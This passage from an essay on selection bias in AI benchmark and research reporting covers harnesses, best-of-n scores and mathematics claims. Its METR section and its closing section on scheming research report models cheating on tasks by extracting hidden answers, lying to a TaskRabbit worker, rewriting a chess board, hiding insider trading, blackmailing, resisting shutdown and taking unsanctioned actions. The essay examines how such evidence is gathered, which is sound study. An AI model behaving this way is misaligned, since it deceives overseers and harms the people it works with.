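| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

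The two widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six. Choosing the best score matters a lot under the Standard harness, where scores vary widely with reasoning effort, but very little under the Provider Adapter. The harness matters more than the effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

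OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran under the Standard harness. A footnote explains that Astra used OpenAI's own harness, with two changed settings. News reports repeated the comparison without the footnote, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still eight times its predecessor's score, though not thirteen times.

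OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness makes its models look worse than they are. OpenAI said the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

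OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, so they are sensible for estimating what customers can get from a model. But OpenAI looked for the problem because the scores were surprisingly low, and it mentions that this had happened before with another benchmark. A company has less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score. If developers mostly look for faults that lower their results, published scores will rise even when every correction is justified.

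A comparison between companies' models is fair only if the models get similar help. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, while the model's official score was 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of games. But if the claim is even roughly right, most of the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from the harness.

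Writers also have several human scores to choose from. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median for people who completed the level, and leaving out those who didn't finish probably makes it harder to beat.

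Writers have even more choice when comparing costs. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculates that the same amount of energy as a tester's brain used would cost about 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity. A writer comparing Astra's costs with a person's could use either figure, and the first is about 19,000 times the second.

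### A result that depends on the scoring rule

An evaluator who has fixed the tasks, model and harness still has to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

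| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

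Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts would bias the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks that it can't otherwise do. It also left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

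METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so an essayist who quotes 11.3 hours or 270 hours as METR's finding is quoting a number that METR didn't endorse. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing systems. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might cheat less in a slightly different test.

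OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, and that both sides understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. An agreement like this could bias the published record even if every published report were accurate, because readers wouldn't see the reports a company had blocked.

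### Reporting the best of several variants

Noise in test scores can also help a developer that makes several versions of a model and reports only the best result. Suppose it tests n equally good versions once each. Each score is the true score plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will be

expected best score = true score + σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

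Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. The integral over all x is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, and it depends only on n.

If every version has a 60% chance of answering each question on a 200-question test correctly, the standard deviation of the score is about 3.5 percentage points.

| Versions tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Expected best score |
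|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 66.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 68.7% |

The developer can test ten equally good versions and report a gain of more than five points. Testing 100 versions instead of 10 adds only one more standard deviation to the gain. Longer tests reduce the gain, and with 2,000 questions the best of ten versions would gain an average of only 1.7 points.

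The calculation exaggerates the gain if the versions tend to miss the same questions, because their random errors are then correlated. Real versions may also differ in quality, and then a higher score is partly a sign of a better model. If the true differences have the same spread as the random errors, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The developer can find out how much of the advantage is real by testing the winner again on new questions.

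In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of selection distorted Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between answers from two unnamed models. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and withhold disappointing results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have made the best rating about two standard deviations too high.

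The researchers also found that companies received unequal amounts of data from the votes, which the companies could use to improve their models. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. This gave them an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't make their figures wrong.

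LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit more models. It said it published scores only for models that companies had released, which prevents a company from simply reporting its highest test score. It also objected to simulations that treated the variants as equally good, comparing this to calling the best shooter in professional basketball an average player who got lucky.

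LMArena is right that the best of 27 different variants may really be better than the rest, and new votes after release can correct a rating that was too high by luck. But this helps users only if they get the version that was rated. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the one it had released. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

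### Choosing the datasets

A researcher who tests only one version of a method can still choose favourable datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque et al., 2024) examined this for methods that predict quantities such as electricity demand from past values. It compared many methods on a diverse collection of datasets, then checked how each method ranked on smaller selections. Most studies in the field use four datasets, and with the right four, 46% of the methods could appear to be the best and 77% could appear in the top three.

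These percentages show what a researcher could do by choosing datasets, not how often researchers do it. The risk of wrongly identifying a method as the best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three. Recent deep-learning methods were more sensitive to the choice than classical ones, so a new method's success on four datasets deserves particular caution.

### Evidence against widespread distortion

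Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of benchmarks doesn't greatly distort estimates of overall AI progress. Their main estimate is that the best models improved by 0.55 capability units a year. They repeated the analysis 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, and got a median of 0.54 units and a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64.

They also tested directly whether models do better on benchmarks that developers have a reason to target. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. To compare tests of similar difficulty, they used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each set.

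The two estimates needed a common scale, so Ho and colleagues put one benchmark, called the anchor, in both sets and fixed its difficulty. They repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. They describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, though it is closer to a fifth at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year.

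To see whether chance could explain the gap, they divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-value, the share of random divisions that produced a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. If the gaps from random divisions roughly follow a normal curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant.

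The way Ho and colleagues sorted the benchmarks may also hide some of the effect. A benchmark counts as optimized-for if even one developer reported a single score on it. Developers can also train for a benchmark without publishing a score. Both problems make the two groups more alike, which would tend to shrink the gap between them.

The statistical model also can't detect targeted training that raises every AI system's results on a benchmark equally. It would estimate that the benchmark was easier, not that the systems were less capable than they look. Sharing an anchor between the two estimates doesn't solve this, because any boost on the anchor affects both. The test is better at detecting when some developers' systems, or some generations of systems, gained more from such training than others.

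The researchers' choice of data matters too. They left out models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because these could skew the results and rarely had scores on other tests. Where a model had scores from several evaluation settings, they used the highest. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own consistent tests, and the rest from outside sources. Their result is therefore reassuring about a broad index that combines many tests, but it is much weaker evidence about the few scores that a company puts at the top of an announcement.

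### Academic papers that test outdated models

Published scores can also make AI look weaker than it is. Academic researchers often test models that are no longer among the best and describe the results as findings about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini, a small model, tested without reasoning or tools. The study's abstract says that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either one can't tell from it that the study tested only one weak system.

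To find out how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 met their criteria for studies that tested named models on practical tasks. The papers covered subjects including medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details, mostly from titles and abstracts, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

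They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far each paper's best model trailed the best model publicly available at the time of the test, rather than at publication. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or about eight months of progress at the rate Epoch found after April 2024. The gap grew by about 4 points per publication year.

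The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read, only 18.4% gave a test date. For the others, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap from 10.45 points to 3.83, while assuming no delay increases it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model they could score, the median was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from unusually careful researchers, but their smaller gap is a good reason not to quote 10.45 alone.

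In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model used was apparently GPT-3.5 or older. Most of these papers mentioned only "ChatGPT", however, and some may have used a newer version. Gringras and Salahshoor counted "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. When they instead assigned a model according to the date, the median gap across all papers fell only slightly, to 9.01 points.

The researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and this share was rising. Many papers also omit details that readers need to interpret a score. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% said in the abstract whether it was on. Of the full texts that the researchers could check, only 21.2% gave this information.

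Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, left out important details of the set-up, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the system with people. In fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all of these faults. This share is much smaller than the 52.5% with general conclusions because many of those papers tested a reasonably current model or included a human comparison.

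Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. A better model might still fail at the same task. Researchers may have good reasons for using older models, such as cost, limited access or the time a careful study takes.

The two researchers had expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best, but they found no such difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This doesn't support the suspicion that critics of AI choose weak models to get the failures they want. But the lag still weakens negative conclusions more, because an old model's success proves that AI can do a task, while its failure doesn't prove that a newer model would fail too.

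## Choosing which attempts and anecdotes to report

A benchmark score covers every question in the test, including those the model got wrong. But many of the AI examples people remember are single outputs, such as a proof, a story, a lie or an absurd mistake. Somebody chose each one from a number of attempts, and readers seldom learn how many.

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

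P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |

One success proves that the system can sometimes do the task, which is enough to support an existence claim. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, what consequences the failures have, or how much work people did to find the good output. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 20 at a rate of 5%. If an expert needs an hour to check each attempt, finding one success takes an average of 20 hours of expert time, even if the system produced it in a minute. If a computer can check the attempts,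 a 5% success rate may be adequate.

OpenAI gave readers some of this information in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. The most famous sample was a news story about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI labelled the story as the result of ten tries. It also said that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, the model wrote reasonable text about half the time.

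A model that could write such a story only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten tries. Anyone who reprinted the story without the label therefore made GPT-2 look more reliable than OpenAI had claimed. Even the chosen version describes the unicorns as "four-horned". The story was still good evidence of progress if earlier models couldn't have written one like it in a thousand tries.

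### Solved problems without a denominator

Mathematics shows how much the number of attempts matters even when the chosen output is correct. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is right, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI said that the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total, but it didn't say how many problems the model had attempted. Willison (2026) pointed out the omission on his blog, though he took the $2,000 to be the cost of each solution.

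The cost per success depends on the missing number of problems tried. At $200 per problem, the ten successes would have cost $400 each if the model had tried 20 problems and $20,000 each if it had tried 1,000.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises his other concerns: companies often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the system, and part of the solution may already have been in the system's training data. The paper adds that companies rarely try different models on the same problems.

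None of this makes the achievements less important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the best results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Adamczewski call the AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems a watershed. Bloom had earlier criticised people for using his list to measure AI progress, because many of the problems were obscure and easy. Two of the three solutions were among OpenAI's ten results, and they would be just as important if the model had failed on 1,000 other problems.

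An existence claim requires an example that other people can check. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the company's claim until they can read the proof.

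### From 700 problems to four new results

Google DeepMind's researchers took a more informative approach to Bloom's list. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research system built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 Erdős problems that the website then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened at each stage.

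| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new results | 4 | 0.6% |

The biggest surprise is the drop from 63 to 13. The other 50 answers were valid but solved a misinterpreted version of the problem, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, but more often Aletheia had misunderstood a technical term or convention. Checking the proofs by computer wouldn't have caught this, because they were correct.

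Of the 13 remaining answers, five identified solutions already in the literature, and four were solutions that Aletheia seems to have found independently but that someone else had found earlier. Two of the other four solved only part of a problem. The experts on the project didn't think any of these four deserved its own research paper, and they compared some of them to student exercises.

A company that wanted publicity could have announced 63 correct answers to open Erdős problems, and a critic could have replied that 68.5% of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed. Both figures are accurate, but readers couldn't learn from either that the system produced about one new result for every 175 problems.

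Even the full table may miss some successes. Aletheia's checker rejected 488 answers, and a few may have been right, but the team didn't have enough experts to examine them. But the count of new results is an upper limit, because someone may yet find an earlier solution. It was once as high as nine and fell as people searched the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives an outdated split of five new solutions and eight from the literature.

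A problem listed as "open" on Bloom's site may also have been solved already. The label means roughly that at least one mathematician searched for a published solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which OpenAI's model located published solutions that the site had missed. Finding these solutions was useful, but it isn't the same as solving ten open problems.

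Problem 397 shows how a result can look less impressive after it is announced. Aletheia found a counterexample, and another group later found the same one with GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that people generally regard the Erdős solutions from that January as low-hanging fruit.

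Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice and stressed their failures. They also object to people citing tasks that AI finished faster than a person would have as evidence that it is "accelerating science". Those cases leave out the hours that experts spend checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. In their own project, checking the proofs took less effort than finding out whether each one was new and answered the right question.

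### A fixed list of hard problems

A fairer comparison between models requires a list of problems that nobody can change after seeing the results. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 65 of the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Five models each got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

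Under the rules, Adamczewski and Bloom also left Astra's most striking result out of the score. Astra disproved a conjecture about sets of whole numbers that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". But Epoch AI had measured Astra's spending at another model's lower prices, which let it exceed the limit. At the correct prices, the disproof cost $405.

They then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68.

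| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra had two to five completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and solved none of them.

These results show that the formula for repeated attempts can overestimate how many problems a system will solve. On the 61 conjectures that Astra tried more than once, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, Astra should have solved about 13 of those conjectures at least once. It solved only five, because its successes were concentrated on a few problems it could solve almost every time. More attempts help with problems like 548 and 571, but may never help with a problem beyond the system's ability.

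A few failures aren't enough to show which kind of problem it is. A system with a 50% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt would fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time.

A writer could truthfully report that AI solved an open Erdős problem for $47, the cost of the cheapest of the six successes on problem 74. But all the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. In the benchmark run, the two successful attempts cost $465, while the whole run cost roughly $20,000. Most of the money went on failed attempts, which ran until they hit the limit. The $2,000 in OpenAI's August announcement covered only the model's cost of finding the announced solutions.

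The 3% is AI's success rate on problems that Bloom deliberately picked for being hard, not on Erdős problems in general. He says his choice also reflects his own tastes. He had to leave out every famous problem that AI had already solved, including the three watershed cases, so a list of the most interesting problems drawn up a year earlier would probably have given AI a higher success rate. Requiring proofs in Lean lowers the score too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* compares writing them to a separate project on top of the mathematical breakthrough.

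Other projects have also reported how many problems they attempted, using easier or less selective lists. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in one public Lean collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5%, but these fully settled only four problems, because some statements were parts or variants of a problem.

First Proof, another project, uses research questions that their authors have solved without publishing the answers. In the first round, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared its attempts, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That 70% combines passes from all four systems, so even the best one may have scored lower.

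### The denominator for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and this time it disclosed how many problems the model had attempted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number at roughly 4,000 and reports that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which looks like a success rate.

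The 9.3% figure counts families of results, so the share of problems solved could be different. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, but some families contain only progress on a problem instead of a solution. If many are like that or contain errors, the share of problems solved could be lower than 9.3%. It could be higher if the model also solved many minor problems, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

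OpenAI didn't release the problems that its model failed to solve. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks it should, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). With that list, mathematicians could see whether the model mostly failed on harder problems, or did well in some fields and badly in others. They could also give the same problems to other systems.

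Infobae also reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. If they are right, the denominator means something different, because a system that chooses its own questions can favour those it is likely to answer.

The number of successes was also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 main results came with proofs that a computer could check at the time of release. Infobae later put the share at about 42%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about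 OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes all three withdrawals to a single sign error and reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but nobody can check hundreds of papers in a day, so the error rate is at least that high. It is also too early to treat the withdrawals as typical of the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

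OpenAI said that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The release is much more informative than the August selection of ten, but readers still can't learn from it what a typical attempt achieves.

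### Lists of absurd errors

The same formula applies to failures. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, 20 people who each ask it once have a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. If a million people each ask a question that the model gets wrong once in 1,000 times, about 1,000 of them will get a wrong answer that they can screenshot and share.

One wrong answer shows that the model is unreliable under that prompt. Even a low error rate can matter a great deal, since a system that is 95% reliable at each step will complete a 20-step job without error only 36% of the time. But a single failure doesn't show that the model usually fails, that it would fail if the question were worded differently, or that later models will fail too.

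For a while, AI systems famously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", often finding two instead of three. Language models process text as tokens, which are usually longer than one letter, so they don't receive the word as separate letters. This explains why a model might fail at something so easy for a child, but a model can overcome the problem by learning to spell the word out before counting. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that researchers at AI companies could already see that their next models would have no trouble with such questions.

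The same article describes an older weakness. Around 2021, OpenAI gave children aged nine to 12 a test of basic word problems. They scored 60%, while an AI system that OpenAI had trained on thousands of such problems scored 55%. By 2023, OpenAI's best model did the test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Models still miscounted letters around that time, so a writer could have made AI look foolish or impressive by choosing which result to report.

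These two failures are also selected examples. People retell them because later models overcame them completely. They don't show that every weakness will disappear. A fair test would take an old list of failures, run every item several times on current models and report how many remain. A failure that persists across different prompts and several generations of models is much better evidence of a lasting limit than a screenshot of a new failure.

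### What ape-language research suggests about AI scheming

Anecdotes also play a large part in research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by 12 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this research repeats mistakes from earlier attempts to teach language to apes. The researchers say they want better evidence because the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously.

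In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a phrase, or she may have named the water and then the bird. To tell the difference, researchers needed to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, and how often sensible pairs would occur by chance. According to Summerfield and colleagues, ape-language researchers noted the most impressive feats without working out such a baseline.

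The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky. But when he recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

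Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in the best-known story about GPT-4. In a pre-release test, the model claimed to be blind to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Nobody has published the prompts and full transcript, so readers can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

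Summerfield and colleagues have other objections that counting wouldn't solve. In some experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and report its failure to shut down as resistance to human control. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two. Such experiments need a control condition to show whether the model is seeking to avoid shutdown or just handling contradictory instructions badly.

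A rate can also mislead if the definition behind it is too broad. In one study of AI systems playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence that o3 often hacks the game. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though such moves may just be bad ones.

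Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a striking example also say how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. This is easier in AI research than it was in ape research, since researchers can run the same prompt hundreds of times and publish every transcript. They acknowledge that many researchers who study scheming already share their data and code and report rates, but complain that discussion of the results still often centres on the most compelling examples.

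Researchers who study scheming in AI models can reply that one case is enough to refute the claim that a model never misbehaves. In one experiment, a model running a fictional share portfolio traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said they were offering a single example as an existence proof, not estimating how likely the behaviour was in practice. This is a legitimate use of an anecdote, as long as later writers don't turn it into a claim about what models usually do.

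The reply is stronger when rare failures could do serious harm. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on each run has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in 10,000 runs. A widely used model may run far more often than that, so a low failure rate in testing may give little reassurance. Testing a model under extreme pressure is also reasonable, just as engineers crash cars on purpose.

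But what the test proves depends on how the researchers built it. In another experiment, a model found emails revealing an employee's affair and used them for blackmail. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the researchers acknowledged that their scenario had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. The result shows that a model can resort to blackmail in those conditions, but not how often it would do so in a real workplace. Even a high rate across repeated runs wouldn't show that if the researchers had tried many scenarios and reported the one that produced the most blackmail.

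In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. Knowing the total number of runs lets readers calculate how uncertain the rate is. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. At a rate of 8.2%, ten more runs under the same conditions would have a 57% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. The rate applies to the models, tasks, tools and instructions in those tests, and it could be much higher or lower in ordinary use.

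## How to check whether the examples are representative

The AI Security Institute said how many test runs its 10 incidents came from. Most essays give only the incidents, so readers have to work out the rest for themselves. They can do so in eight steps:

1. Restate the claim as one about existence, frequency or a trend.
2. Name the population.
3. Recover the selection rule.
4. Trace each example to its source.
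5. Find the denominator.
6. Search equally hard for opposing cases.
7. Take a random sample, or take every case that meets a fixed rule.
8. Drop one case or move one date, and see whether the conclusion survives.

The claim that "hard AI benchmarks are solved within about a year and a half" looks convincing if the examples are FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2, but Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions in many subjects, fits it less well. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026. On the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026.

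### Deciding what the claim means

Read as an existence claim, it means that models have gone from failing at least one hard benchmark to nearly perfect scores in under 18 months, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is enough to prove that. Read as a frequency claim, it means that this happens to most hard benchmarks. Read as a trend claim, it means that hard benchmarks don't last as long as they used to. The wording suggests the frequency claim, so that is the one to test.

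Saying that benchmarks saturate quickly isn't the same as saying that hard benchmarks are quickly solved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that leading benchmarks "often saturate within two years of release". The host of a podcast by Epoch AI says that most benchmarks saturate within months and that really good ones may last a year or two. Ho and colleagues say that most saturate too quickly to study long-run trends. An essayist could cite all three to support the claim about hard benchmarks, but none is specifically about hard benchmarks, and "saturate" doesn't always mean "solved".

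*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably. On the paper's saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, the LiveBench benchmark scores 0.99, even though the best models get only about 79% of its questions right.

For this audit, a benchmark is hard if the best model scored below 20% around the time of its release, after a correction for guessing:

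corrected score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the benchmark came out in November 2023. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average, and the score corrected for guessing is about 18%. A benchmark counts as solved if a model's published score reaches 90% within 18 months of the benchmark's release.

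Other definitions would also be reasonable, but an auditor should choose one before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise a defender of the claim could dismiss every slow case as badly designed, and a critic could say that any benchmark solved quickly was never hard.

### Tracing the examples

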